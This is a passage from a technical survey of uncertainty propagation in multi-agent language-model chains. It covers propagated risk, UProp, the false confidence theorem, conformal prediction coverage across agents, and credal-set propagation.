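The researchers tested the method on school mathematics, medical exam questions and short programming tasks, using systems of four agents built on open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. For final answers, the propagated risk was usually better than the last agent's own uncertainty at ranking wrong answers above right ones, with a median relative gain in AUROC of 7.3 percent. The prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well a score picks out the answers to discard first, rose by a median of 41 percent, though often from a low starting value. For agents in the middle of the process, the average gains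 were 6.1 percent in AUROC and 47.6 percent in the prediction rejection ratio.

Results varied a lot. AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.791 for Qwen3-8B answering medical questions in a chain of four agents, but fell from 0.535 to 0.498 in one mathematics test with Gemma. Both measures concern ranking, so they don't show whether 41 percent of the messages with a risk of 0.41 are wrong.

When a parent was wrong, agents that reported the lowest acceptance rates repeated its error 5 percent of the time, while those that reported the highest repeated it 97 percent of the time. But with Qwen3-8B, setting α to 1 everywhere kept most of the AUROC gain in eight of nine settings. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by including earlier agents' uncertainty, even without the reported acceptance rates.

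One of the paper's worked cases shows where the independence assumptions matter. Three agents calculated how many hours each of four painters had worked. Two of them wrongly divided the answer by four, and a summariser followed them. Its local error was only 0.10, but the two wrong agents had risks of 0.20 and 0.30, and it accepted both at 0.9. The third agent was right, with a risk of 0.05 and an acceptance of 0.3. The formula gives

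1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.015) ≈ 0.47.

This is a much better warning than 0.10. But the formula counts the two wrong agents as separate chances of contamination, although they made the same mistake. If the less risky of the two misled the summariser only when the other did too, the risk would be about 0.35. The formula also doesn't penalise the summariser for rejecting the correct answer, unless its local error already reflects that.

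The second independence assumption is that an agent's own mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes it inherits. The researchers acknowledge that misleading context can violate this by making an agent both more likely to make mistakes and more trusting. The formula could then understate the risk.

### Uncertainty from earlier decisions

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, ask how much an agent's decision would vary if earlier decisions had turned out differently. They split the total uncertainty at each step into an intrinsic part, which remains when the earlier decisions are fixed, and an extrinsic part, which the step inherits. For a single hand-off from X to Y, the split is

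H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y).

H is the entropy, and I is the mutual information, the average amount by which learning X would reduce the uncertainty about Y. In the shipment example, a forecast of 0.62 has an entropy of about 0.66. Given the part's condition, B would forecast either 0.8 or 0.2, each with an entropy of 0.50. The remaining 0.16 is the inherited uncertainty. If A sends only the answer "faulty", B's forecast includes its own uncertainty of 0.50 but not the inherited 0.16.

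Calculating the inherited uncertainty directly would require exploring every combination of earlier decisions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. UProp samples complete runs instead. At each step it draws several possible decisions, picks one at random and continues from there. It then estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the possible decisions differed. If they were all the same, the next step inherits none.

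This shortcut assumes that similar decisions lead to similar consequences. That seems reasonable for two nearly identical search queries, but less so for computer commands, where one character can determine which files get deleted. The method also assumes that the same decisions always produce the same response from the environment, so it doesn't account for unreliable tools.

Duan and colleagues tested UProp on operating-system tasks and on questions that require several searches, using models such as GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. It beat methods designed for single answers by 2.3 to 11 percent in AUROC. In these tests, one model made successive decisions. To use the method across a chain, a developer would need to be able to rerun the earlier agents. Consistent errors would again look certain.

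### Reliable steps, unreliable chains

A simpler method is to multiply the agents' confidence in each step, but the product can be wrong even when every step is calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows this with a coin. Suppose an agent has two steps, and it succeeds at both if the coin lands heads and fails at both if it lands tails. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is calibrated. The product is 0.25, but the agent succeeds at both steps half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the agent never succeeds at both. The correct calculation multiplies the probabilities that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did.

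Overconfidence in the steps can therefore make the product too high, while a tendency for successes to occur together can make it too low. The study found both errors. Calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers but 0.36 to 0.53 for chains of four independent questions, almost entirely because of overconfidence. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, dependence between steps mattered more. Multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49 percent, but 62 percent of runs had no wrong step by then.

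At each step, agents in the study also estimated how likely they were to complete the whole task. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates were on average 12 percentage points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. On questions that required searching, another Qwen model also moved from underconfidence to overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of these questions correctly than that Qwen model, but it was overconfident from the start and its calibration error was twice as large.

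In ALFWorld, a forecast based only on the number of steps taken was better than the agents' own. Its AUROC for Qwen's runs was 0.755, compared with 0.533 for Qwen's stated probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B's stated probabilities scored 0.293, so the model tended to be more confident in runs that failed. Correcting them against past results made them almost perfectly calibrated, but only by making them nearly the same for every run, so an agent that receives a calibrated probability can still learn little about the case at hand.

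In each run, a single agent built on its own earlier steps, so the results don't directly measure hand-offs between agents. The study also didn't test UProp. It does show that a developer can't assume an agent late in a process has a better idea of whether the process is working.

### The false confidence theorem

Better models and training might fix these problems. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) raises an objection that would remain even if every agent calculated perfectly. It concerns probabilities that express ignorance about a fixed quantity, such as a satellite's position, rather than how often something happens.

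Suppose a method turns data into a probability distribution Q over the possible values of a continuous quantity. Choose any level of confidence c and any frequency p, both below 1. The theorem says that, whatever the true value is, there is a false hypothesis H for which

P(Q(H) ≥ c) ≥ p.

For example, there is a false hypothesis to which the method will assign at least 99 percent probability in at least 95 percent of data sets. This requires only that the distribution has a density without infinite peaks, a condition that most Bayesian methods in use meet.

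The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the distribution almost never puts more than 1 percent of its probability there. The distribution therefore almost always puts at least 99 percent on the false hypothesis that the value lies outside the region.

The satellite case shows how this can matter. Two satellites collide if they pass within a distance R, their combined size. Analysts estimate how far apart the satellites will be, with a standard deviation of S in each direction. The calculated probability of a collision is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it is then

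1 − exp(−R² / 2S²).

When S equals R, the calculated probability of collision is at most 39 percent. When S is ten times R, it is at most 0.5 percent, so the analyst will always be at least 99.5 percent confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. This happens because the collision zone stays the same size as the distribution spreads out, so less of the probability falls inside it. Balch and colleagues note that orbit errors are usually hundreds of metres, while satellites are only metres across, so S is normally more than ten times R.

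A low alarm threshold only partly solves the problem. A NASA team treated encounters as high risk if the calculated probability was above 0.044 percent. The table shows how the quality of the data would affect the detection of a head-on collision:

| S divided by R | Highest possible collision probability (%) | Chance of a high-risk warning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 91.2 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 64.8 |
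| 40 | 0.03 | 0 |

The falling probability would make sense if the spread came from real randomness. If a satellite on a collision course fires a badly controlled thruster in a random direction, it becomes safer as the push gets stronger. Measuring its path with a worse instrument also lowers the calculated probability, but the satellite is no safer because its path hasn't changed.

A receiver that sees only "collision probability 0.03 percent" can't tell whether the number is low because the objects will probably miss by a wide margin or because the data are poor. It still can't tell after using the number correctly in the law of total probability.

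### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can reply that the theorem shows only that some such false hypotheses exist, and that many of them are harmless. Suppose a mountain is exactly 3,000 metres high. A surveyor will be almost certain that its height is not within a millimetre of 3,000 metres. This is false, but nobody would base a decision on it. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, agree that the existence of such hypotheses isn't worrying in itself. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that their existence is in a sense obvious, and that this is partly why statisticians have largely not taken the theorem seriously. On this point he cites *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020), a published comment on the theorem.

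A Bayesian can also argue that if the starting probabilities match how often each kind of encounter occurs, then 0.03 percent of the encounters rated at 0.03 percent will end in a collision, however poor the data. An operator can weigh that risk against the fuel needed to avoid it. Balch and colleagues instead want a guarantee that the method will rarely give high confidence of safety when a collision is coming. Because collisions are so rare, a method can be right on average over all encounters and still miss nearly every collision.

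The average is reassuring only if someone knows the right starting probabilities. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, restates the theorem for cases with no prior information, where a Bayesian has to use a default prior. He also rejects the idea that hypotheses about small regions can be ignored, since a small region can contain the truth. For example, a collision is the outcome the operator cares about, even though it occupies a tiny part of the possible outcomes.

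Later work has begun to identify which hypotheses false confidence affects. Martin's 2024 paper reports that linear hypotheses, such as "this quantity is greater than 5", are basically safe. It proves that, in a standard model with normally distributed errors, false confidence affects the hypothesis that the true value lies outside a convex region when it actually lies on the region's edge. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The hypothesis "no collision" has this form, because it means that the satellites' separation lies outside a disc. In one of Martin's examples, a point in the plane lies exactly 1 unit from the origin. The false hypothesis that it lies further away gets a probability above 0.6 whatever the data.

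Carmichael and Williams found the most severe cases when a question combines several unknown quantities in a non-linear way. In one example, the true averages of two noisy measurements were 0.1 and 0.01, so their ratio was 10. In more than 80 percent of simulated data sets with 100 observations of each measurement, the standard Bayesian calculation gave at least 95 percent probability to the false claim that the ratio was outside the range from 6 to 14. The example is extreme because the noise was much larger than the second average. For the average of a single measurement, they found a milder effect that shrank as the data increased.

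The shipment example avoids the problem as long as its probabilities are known frequencies. If the agents estimated the fault rate and the delay rates from a few records, the overall delay rate would be a non-linear function of uncertain quantities, because it sums their products. Martin conjectures that all non-linear hypotheses are at least mildly affected, but nobody has proved this, and the effect here could be too small to matter.

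Balch and colleagues recommend against using collision probability to measure the risk to satellites. An operator can instead draw a region around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen frequency, and move a satellite whenever two regions overlap. This limits the rate of missed collisions to a level the operator chooses. Worse data make the regions larger, so the satellites look less safe and the operator has to move them more often.

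## What guarantee survives when each agent returns a set of answers?

A set-valued answer has known coverage when it contains the true value with a chosen frequency. For a satellite's position, the set is a region. An agent built on a language model can return a list of candidates, for example one long enough to include the right answer in 90 percent of cases. The standard way to build such sets is conformal prediction, which works with any model, even one whose probabilities are badly calibrated.

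### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with a simple version called split conformal prediction. The developer needs a trained model and some calibration cases, which have known answers and played no part in the training. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer looks unusual for its input. If the model outputs probabilities, one minus the answer's probability will do.
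2. Calculate the score of the true answer in each of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort these scores and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the share of misses the developer will tolerate.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose agent A has to name the defect in a pump part. Its developer calibrates it on 99 past parts with α = 0.1, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, A keeps every defect it gives a probability of at least 0.15. For a part with probabilities of 0.5 for a crack, 0.3 for a worn seal, 0.12 for a wrong size and 0.08 for a bad casting, A sends "crack or worn seal".

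The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

If nothing distinguishes the new part from the 99 old ones, the score of its true defect is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. That score has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true defect.

This argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. The argument doesn't require a good model. A poor model gives high scores to true answers, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

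However, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 80 percent of the parts come from common pumps, A's sets could contain the true defect for all of those parts and only half of the rest, and coverage would still be 90 percent. A downstream agent that handles only rare pumps would then receive sets that omit the true defect half the time.

### Two agents in series

Suppose B receives "crack or worn seal" and has to predict the day the shipment will leave. Either defect could be the true one, so B predicts a set of days for each. The set for a crack is Wednesday or Thursday, and the set for a worn seal is Tuesday or Wednesday. B then passes on the union of the two sets, which is Tuesday to Thursday.

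The union can miss the true day only if A's set leaves out the true defect, or if B's set for the true defect leaves out the true day. The probability that at least one of these happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If A misses with probability at most α₁, and B misses with probability at most α₂ when given the true defect, then

P(the union misses the true day) ≤ α₁ + α₂.

By the union bound, two agents that each miss at most 5 percent of the time give at least 90 percent coverage, however their errors are related. B's set for the wrong defect may add wrong days, but it can't remove the right one. The developer must calibrate B on cases where its input is the true defect, which requires a record of the true defects.

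Li, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied this result in *TRAQ* to a system that searches for relevant passages and has a language model answer the question from each one. They tested it on four collections of questions. The final sets usually contained the right answer more often than the target required, because the model sometimes answered correctly even from an irrelevant passage. With GPT-3.5, the average set contained 2.0 to 3.6 different answers at a target of 50 percent, depending on the collection, and 5.9 to 12.6 at a target of 90 percent. When asked who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland, the system returned five names, including the correct one, James Mason, and two wrong ones, Lady Gaga and Garland.

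The test was easier than ordinary use because the researchers kept only questions for which the search could find the right passage among its top 20 results and the model could produce a correct answer within 30 attempts. Calibration can't add an answer that the model never produces, so coverage on unfiltered questions would probably be lower.

The basic guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples a developer might have drawn. Li and colleagues tried a stricter version that holds with 90 percent confidence for the sample actually drawn. At a coverage target of 90 percent, it increased the average set for biomedical questions from 8.9 answers to 16.3.

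### Coverage in longer chains

The union bound holds for any number of agents, but the guarantee weakens with each added agent. The table shows how often every agent's set contains the true answer to its own question, if each set misses that answer 10 percent of the time.

| Agents | All miss on the same cases (%) | Independent misses (%) | Guaranteed minimum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
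| 2 | 90 | 81 | 80 |
| 3 | 90 | 72.9 | 70 |
| 6 | 90 | 53.1 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 34.9 | 0 |

For two agents, Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, gives the exact probability that at least one of them misses:

p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the agents' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Li measured this correlation in a system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. It averaged 0.30 across six open models and two data sets, apparently because some traffic was hard to judge at both stages. With miss rates of 10 percent, a correlation of 0.30 would reduce the combined miss rate from 19 percent to 16.3.

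With three or more agents, the correlations between every pair don't determine how often at least one agent misses. Li constructs two hypothetical chains of three agents. In both, each agent misses half the time and each pair misses together 27 percent of the time, but at least one agent misses in 73 percent of runs of one chain and 96 percent of runs of the other.

The product rule behind the 72.9 percent can also give a guarantee, but only if each agent's miss rate stays within its stated limit among the cases that all the earlier agents got right. Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't ensure this, because it limits the miss rate only on average over all cases.

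To get 90 percent coverage for the whole chain, a developer can divide the permitted 10 percent miss rate equally among the agents (the Bonferroni correction). Each of three agents then needs 96.7 percent coverage, and each of six needs 98.3 percent. In a chain of six, each agent also needs at least 59 calibration cases. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the sorted list, and the agent has to return every possible answer.

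The Bonferroni correction tends to be too cautious when agents' misses overlap, but proving that they overlap takes data. If two agents miss together in 2 percent of cases, a developer must check about 150 cases with known answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one joint miss. When Li checked enough cases of the whole system, the bound on its miss rate was 13.7 percent tighter than Bonferroni's. A bound assembled from separate reports on each agent and their overlap was only 0.6 percent tighter.

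### Sets that grow

Passing on whole sets can also produce too many candidates. If every agent returns two candidates for each input, there are up to four after two agents and up to 32 after five. The five agents also have to process up to 31 inputs in total instead of five. The Bonferroni correction makes this worse. If the higher coverage it requires raises the number of candidates per input from two to three, the limit after five agents rises from 32 to 243.

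The growth slows when different branches lead to the same answer, as when both of B's sets included Wednesday. In the TRAQ experiments, Li and colleagues merged answers with the same meaning. The search typically returned about 15 passages, but the final sets at 90 percent coverage averaged no more than 12.6 answers on any collection.

Merging helps less when there are few possible answers. If B only has to predict whether the shipment will be late, its set contains both possible answers whenever one branch leads to "late" and another to "on time", even if A considers one branch very unlikely. Some conformal methods instead produce credal sets, which can show that a branch is unlikely.

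### Calibrating on the largest score

The Bonferroni correction gives each agent its own threshold. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) instead uses one threshold for the whole chain. For each calibration case, the developer calculates the score of the true answer at every stage and keeps only the largest. The developer then sets the threshold from these scores in the usual way.

The proof relies on a simple fact. All the scores are below a threshold exactly when the largest one is. If s₁ to s_K are the scores at the K stages and q is the threshold, then

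P(every stage's set contains its true answer) = P(max(s₁, …, s_K) ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

The scores within a case can depend on each other in any way, as long as the cases are exchangeable. The permitted misses do not need to be divided up.

Kotte tested this on a chain of three models that find names in a sentence, link each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and assign the name one of 18 types. The test used 1,000 sentences from news articles for calibration and 500 for testing. The table gives the reported coverage of all three stages together.

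| Target (%) | Each stage calibrated separately (%) | Bonferroni (%) | PASC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| 90 | 86.5 | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| 80 | 65.7 | 88.7 | 76.6 |

The theorem is sound, but the experiment, from a single-author preprint, is weak evidence for the method. One problem is that the theorem concerns the score of the true answer, but Kotte defines the experiment's scores using each model's own top answer. If the code follows those definitions, the 96.4 percent is the share of sentences on which all three models were confident enough, and a confident mistake counts as covered.

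PASC also covered less than the theory predicts, reaching only 76.6 percent at the 80 percent target. In one of Kotte's checks, with a 95 percent target, the name-finding stage covered 90.6 percent of the actual test sentences. When Kotte repeatedly shuffled the calibration and test sentences together, coverage averaged 95.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The test sentences therefore seem to have been harder than the calibration sentences, which would break exchangeability and could explain the shortfall.

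At the 90 percent target, the theorem limits coverage to about 90.1 percent unless some scores are tied, so the reported 96.4 percent is surprisingly high. Many tied scores could explain both this and why PASC's coverage was the same for two different targets. Kotte reports that the 96.4 percent did not vary across five random splits of the data, but if the test sentences changed each time, chance alone should have moved it by about 0.8 points.

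Kotte argues that PASC's extra coverage did not require larger sets, because the average set had 1.083 members with all three methods. However, this average matches the third stage's set size in every row of the full results, so it may not reflect the other two stages. Bonferroni and PASC also had the same 90 percent coverage target, and a less cautious method usually has the advantage of smaller sets. With 200 calibration sentences, PASC did produce smaller sets, averaging 1.122 answers with 93.4 percent coverage, compared with 1.271 answers and 96.4 percent coverage for Bonferroni.

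### What a joint guarantee covers

PASC guarantees that every stage's set contains the true answer for that stage. In Kotte's chain, each model passes a single output to the next, so the sets don't multiply. But if A's top answer is "crack" and the true defect is a worn seal, B works only from "crack", even if A's set also included the worn seal. B's set can still include the true day, because the threshold is set higher to allow for similar mistakes in the calibration cases.

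A customer who only wants to know the departure day doesn't need every stage to be right. The chain can identify the wrong defect and still give the right day, but PASC counts that run as a miss. A guarantee for every stage is more useful to an engineer who has to repair the pump and needs to know the true defect.

The largest-score method can also work with whole sets. The developer would compute A's score for the true defect and B's score for the true day given that defect, then take the larger. If it is below the threshold, A's set contains the true defect and B's set for that defect contains the true day, so the union of B's sets contains the true day too. This gives 90 percent coverage without splitting the permitted misses between A and B, but the number of sets can still multiply.

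*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used essentially the same calibration method as PASC, three years earlier. It takes the lowest confidence the robot's planner gave to a correct action anywhere in a sequence, which is the same as taking the largest score. When a set contains more than one action, the robot asks a person to choose. The next step then starts from one correct action, so neither errors nor candidates accumulate. The guarantee assumes that the person chooses correctly, and the robot might have to ask often in a long chain.

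Both methods require every stage's scores on the same calibration cases. Li points out that these scores may be impossible to get when the agents come from different companies or keep only a record of passes and failures. In that case, the developer can still use the union bound.

### Calibrating whole runs

If only the final answer matters, a developer can treat the entire chain as one model and doesn't need to record the true intermediate answers. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes a way to do this without access to the model's probabilities. The developer samples many answers to a question, ranks them by how often they occur and keeps the top M, using calibration to choose M. A 90 percent target then applies to the final answer, however many agents the chain has.

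The disadvantage is that agents in the middle of the chain get no guarantee about what they receive. The developer also can't tell which agent caused a miss, and has to recalibrate the chain after replacing any agent.

Calibrating complete runs also avoids an error that can arise when each step depends on the previous set. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (Lin, Zhou et al., 2026) studies systems that answer questions by following links in a database of facts. To find where the director of *Inception* studied, such a system must first find the director, then the university. If its first set leaves out Christopher Nolan, it can't reach the right university.

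If a developer calibrates the second step on the answers in the first step's set, the second step's scores depend on the first step's threshold. That threshold is calculated from all the calibration questions, so each question's second score depends on the other questions too. The new question was not used to calculate the threshold, so its score is no longer exchangeable with theirs. The developer could avoid this by setting the first threshold on separate data or by calibrating the second step on true inputs.

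Lin and colleagues instead score whole paths and calibrate one question at a time. Compared with earlier conformal methods, their system raised coverage by 45 percent and reduced set size by 52 percent on average. Part of the improvement may come from a new model they trained to score the paths, since better scores make smaller sets possible.

### Tracing an error to one agent

*Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) presents a method for numerical forecasts that keeps an overall guarantee and estimates which agent is responsible for an error. Suppose agent A predicts that a repair will take two days, but it takes four. Agent B uses A's prediction to forecast a three-day delay, but would have forecast five days given the true repair time. The actual delay is six days.

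B's own error is the one it would have made with the right input, here one day. The total error is three days. The difference of two days is the part the method attributes to A. The total error can never be more than the sum of the two parts, so the developer can set a separate margin for each:

forecast ± (margin for A's part + margin for B's part).

If the margins fail with probabilities of at most c and d, then by the union bound the interval covers the true delay with probability at least 1 − c − d.

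The split is most useful when conditions change. If A's sensors begin to drift, A's part of the error should grow while B's stays about the same, and the developer can retrain A alone. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated changes and on supply-chain and stock-market data. It maintained coverage better than standard conformal methods when a change affected one stage. They also developed a version that adjusts the weight of each part as new results arrive.

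The method needs past data on the true intermediate values, such as actual repair times. It can also miss an error by A. Suppose the true delay is six days. B would forecast seven days from the true repair time, but forecasts five from A's estimate. Both forecasts are off by one day, so the method attributes none of the error to A.

### Agents that react to one another

Exchangeability is hard to maintain when agents adapt to what other agents do. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the assumption of exchangeability excludes many settings in which active AI agents generate the data or choose what to ask. An agent's action influences what it sees next, so later data don't come from the same distribution as earlier data.

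This dependence is harmless if it stays within a run. Ren and colleagues treated each complete sequence as one case, so only the sequences had to be independent. The guarantee can fail when the runs change, either because an agent remembers earlier runs or because its developer calibrates it alone and then places it in a group. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage fell from 90 to 74 percent when models could read answers from peers that all agreed on the same wrong option. The questions had not changed, but the models gave lower probabilities to the correct answers.

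Introducing sets can itself cause such a change. If B's developer calibrated it on single defects and A starts sending lists, B may respond differently to each candidate because the others are also in its input. The two-agent guarantee applies only if B handles each candidate separately, as it did during calibration.

When conditions drift gradually, a developer can give recent calibration cases more weight. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber et al., 2022) showed that this can substantially reduce the loss of coverage. Weighting is less likely to help with a sudden change, such as replacing A with a new model, because no recent cases reflect the change yet.

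A sudden change in the data may at least be detectable. When Li applied a traffic classifier calibrated on one data set to another, its sets missed the true answer every time, although its top answer was right in up to 78 percent of cases. At least 96 percent of the sets were empty because no answer met the old threshold. B can detect an empty set without knowing the true answer, and its developer can treat a run of empty sets as a signal to recalibrate A.

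## How do sets of probabilities travel through a chain?

A credal set can show that one possibility is very unlikely, which a set of answers can't do. To pass a credal set on, B applies the law of total probability, as it would with single probabilities, to every combination of values that the reports allow and keeps all the results.

### Propagating a range

In the shipment example, A puts the probability p of a faulty part at 0.6 to 0.8. B puts the probability of a late shipment at 0.7 to 0.9 if the part is faulty (call this a) and at 0.1 to 0.3 if it is sound (b). The law gives

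P(late) = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If any one of p, a and b changes while the other two stay fixed, the result moves in a straight line, so the extreme results occur at the ends of the ranges. A delay becomes likelier as a or b rises, and also as p rises, because faulty parts cause more delays than sound ones. The two extremes are therefore

- lowest: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46
- highest: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

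B should report that the shipment will be late with probability 0.46 to 0.78, not the 0.7 to 0.9 that followed from the answer "faulty" alone.

If each of the three ranges contains the true frequency for the parts that reach B, the resulting range is guaranteed to contain the true frequency of late shipments, a guarantee the single-number version lacks. But if the ranges are right only 95 percent of the time, the chances of a miss can add up from agent to agent, as they do for sets of answers.

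### When the range stops widening

A's range is 0.2 wide and B's is 0.32 wide. B's own ranges account for 0.2 of that. The other 0.12 is A's width multiplied by 0.6, the same factor by which this step shrinks an error in a single probability.

Suppose the chain goes on, and each later agent answers a new yes-or-no question using ranges like B's: 0.7 to 0.9 if the previous answer is yes, and 0.1 to 0.3 if it is no. The width then follows the rule

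new width = 0.2 + 0.6 × old width.

A range of width 0.5 keeps that width from one step to the next, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Narrower ranges widen towards 0.5, and wider ones shrink towards it. The range settles at 0.25 to 0.75, so it never becomes vacuous, however long the chain is.

Suppose each agent in a chain relays a yes-or-no answer almost faithfully, outputting "yes" with probability 0.9 to 1 if its input is "yes" and 0 to 0.1 if its input is "no". These ranges are half as wide as B's, but the range of probabilities for "yes" still widens along the chain. Each agent turns a range of width w into one of width 0.1 + 0.9w, so the width approaches 1 as the chain gets longer.

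| Steps after A | Agents like B | Nearly faithful relays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.46 to 0.78 | 0.54 to 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.38 to 0.77 | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.28 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.07 to 0.98 |
| Limit | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 |

The width is about 0.53 after five relays and about 0.90 after 20. It grows because of ignorance about the errors, not because of the errors themselves. If every relay were known to flip exactly 5 percent of answers, the probability would approach 0.5 and there would be no range.

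The general rule follows from the same steps. Call the width of each agent's own ranges d, the added imprecision. Call the gap between its "yes" range and its "no" range c, the contraction factor (for B, 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6). If the starting width is w₀, then after n steps it is

wₙ = cⁿw₀ + d(1 + c + c² + … + cⁿ⁻¹).

When c is below 1, the first term approaches 0 and the sum approaches 1/(1 − c), so the width approaches d/(1 − c). This limit is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for agents like B and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for the relays. Halving the width of every agent's ranges without changing the gap would also halve the limit.

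The relays don't necessarily make the worse chain, because a narrow range at the end of a chain may just mean that the last few agents pay little attention to their input. The limit doesn't depend on the starting width or on anything else A reported. Suppose A is certain. After five agents like B, a "yes" from A has become 0.31 to 0.77 and a "no" has become 0.23 to 0.69, so the last agent can hardly tell which one A sent. After five relays, the ranges are 0.59 to 1 for "yes" and 0 to 0.41 for "no", and they don't overlap until the seventh relay.

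### Imprecise Markov chains

Mathematicians studied this problem using imprecise Markov chains long before people chained language models together. A Markov chain moves between states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In an imprecise Markov chain, we know only that those probabilities lie in credal sets.

De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008), in *Imprecise Markov Chains and Their Limit Behaviour*, proved that the credal set in such a chain converges to a single limit, whatever it was at the beginning, if two conditions hold. Some group of states must remain possible from every start once enough steps have passed, and the process must have a guaranteed minimum chance of eventually entering that group. The limit isn't always useful, since the relays satisfy both conditions and their limit is vacuous.

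One of their examples mixes a known process with a small amount ε of complete ignorance. If the known process is a fair coin flip that ignores the current state, the long-run probability of either state ranges from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2, or 0.45 to 0.55 when ε is 0.1. If the known process instead switches state at every step, the same ε eventually destroys all information. The nearly faithful relay is the same kind of mixture, with perfect copying as the known process.

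The rule for the limit still holds as an upper bound when there are more than two states or the ranges have unequal widths. *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (Škulj, 2018) proves that the width after n steps is never more than the expression for wₙ above. Here d is the widest range the process gives to any event in one step, and c is a coefficient of ergodicity, which measures how strongly the next state depends on the current one.

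There are two such coefficients. The weak coefficient compares the upper probabilities of an event from two different starting states. For B these are 0.9 and 0.3, so the coefficient is 0.6. The uniform coefficient is the largest gap that any single choice of rates allows, which for B is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Škulj's bound uses the weak coefficient. With 0.8 in the formula, the bound on the limit would be 0.2/0.2 = 1, which would not exclude any possible value.

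Even so, the bound can be loose. In Škulj's example with three states, c is 0.67, d is 0.34 and the initial width is 0.17. The bound after three steps is about 0.77, but the widest range Škulj calculated was 0.33. A developer can use the formula to check quickly that a design won't end in a vacuous answer, but a high value doesn't prove that it will.

In some processes the range of probabilities narrows again. De Cooman and colleagues analyse systems that fail once some number of their components have failed. Suppose a report is ruined if three or more of the agents working on it make a mistake, and each agent gets its part right with probability 0.8 to 0.9. With ten agents, the report is ruined with probability 0.07 to 0.32. With 100, the range is 0.998 to 1, because failure is almost certain at either error rate. They also mention a student's simulations of how proteins mutate, in which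 the imprecision did not grow very large even after many steps.

### Sending the question up the chain

With three or more possible answers, B's result can be too wide if A reports a separate range for each answer. Suppose A doesn't know which of two suppliers made a part. Parts from one supplier have a crack, a worn seal or a wrong size with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. For parts from the other, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. B knows that these defects delay a shipment with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1.

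With either supplier, or any mixture of the two, the probability that the shipment will be late is exactly 0.5. But if A sends only the ranges (0.2 to 0.6 for a crack, 0.2 to 0.4 for a worn seal, and 0.2 to 0.4 for a wrong size), B can't tell that a worn seal and a wrong size are always equally likely. B has to allow for a worn seal at 0.4 with a wrong size at 0.2, and the reverse, so it gets a range of 0.42 to 0.58 for the probability of a late shipment.

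A could send the full credal set instead, but such sets can become complicated after a few steps. The obvious way to calculate with them is to try every combination of distributions, choosing one from each set at every point the process could reach. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

De Cooman and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from the question. The highest probability of a late shipment is the highest expected score when "late" scores 1 and "on time" scores 0. B's highest expected score is 0.9 if the part is faulty and 0.3 if it is sound. B sends these two scores to A, which calculates its own highest expected score as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Repeating the process with the lowest expected scores gives a lowest probability of 0.46. The bounds are exact, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps.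 In the supplier example, B would send A the scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and A would answer 0.5.

Agents therefore pass scores up the chain and never need to transmit a credal set. However, A must still be available when the question arrives, and must answer again for each new question.

### Credal networks and two kinds of independence

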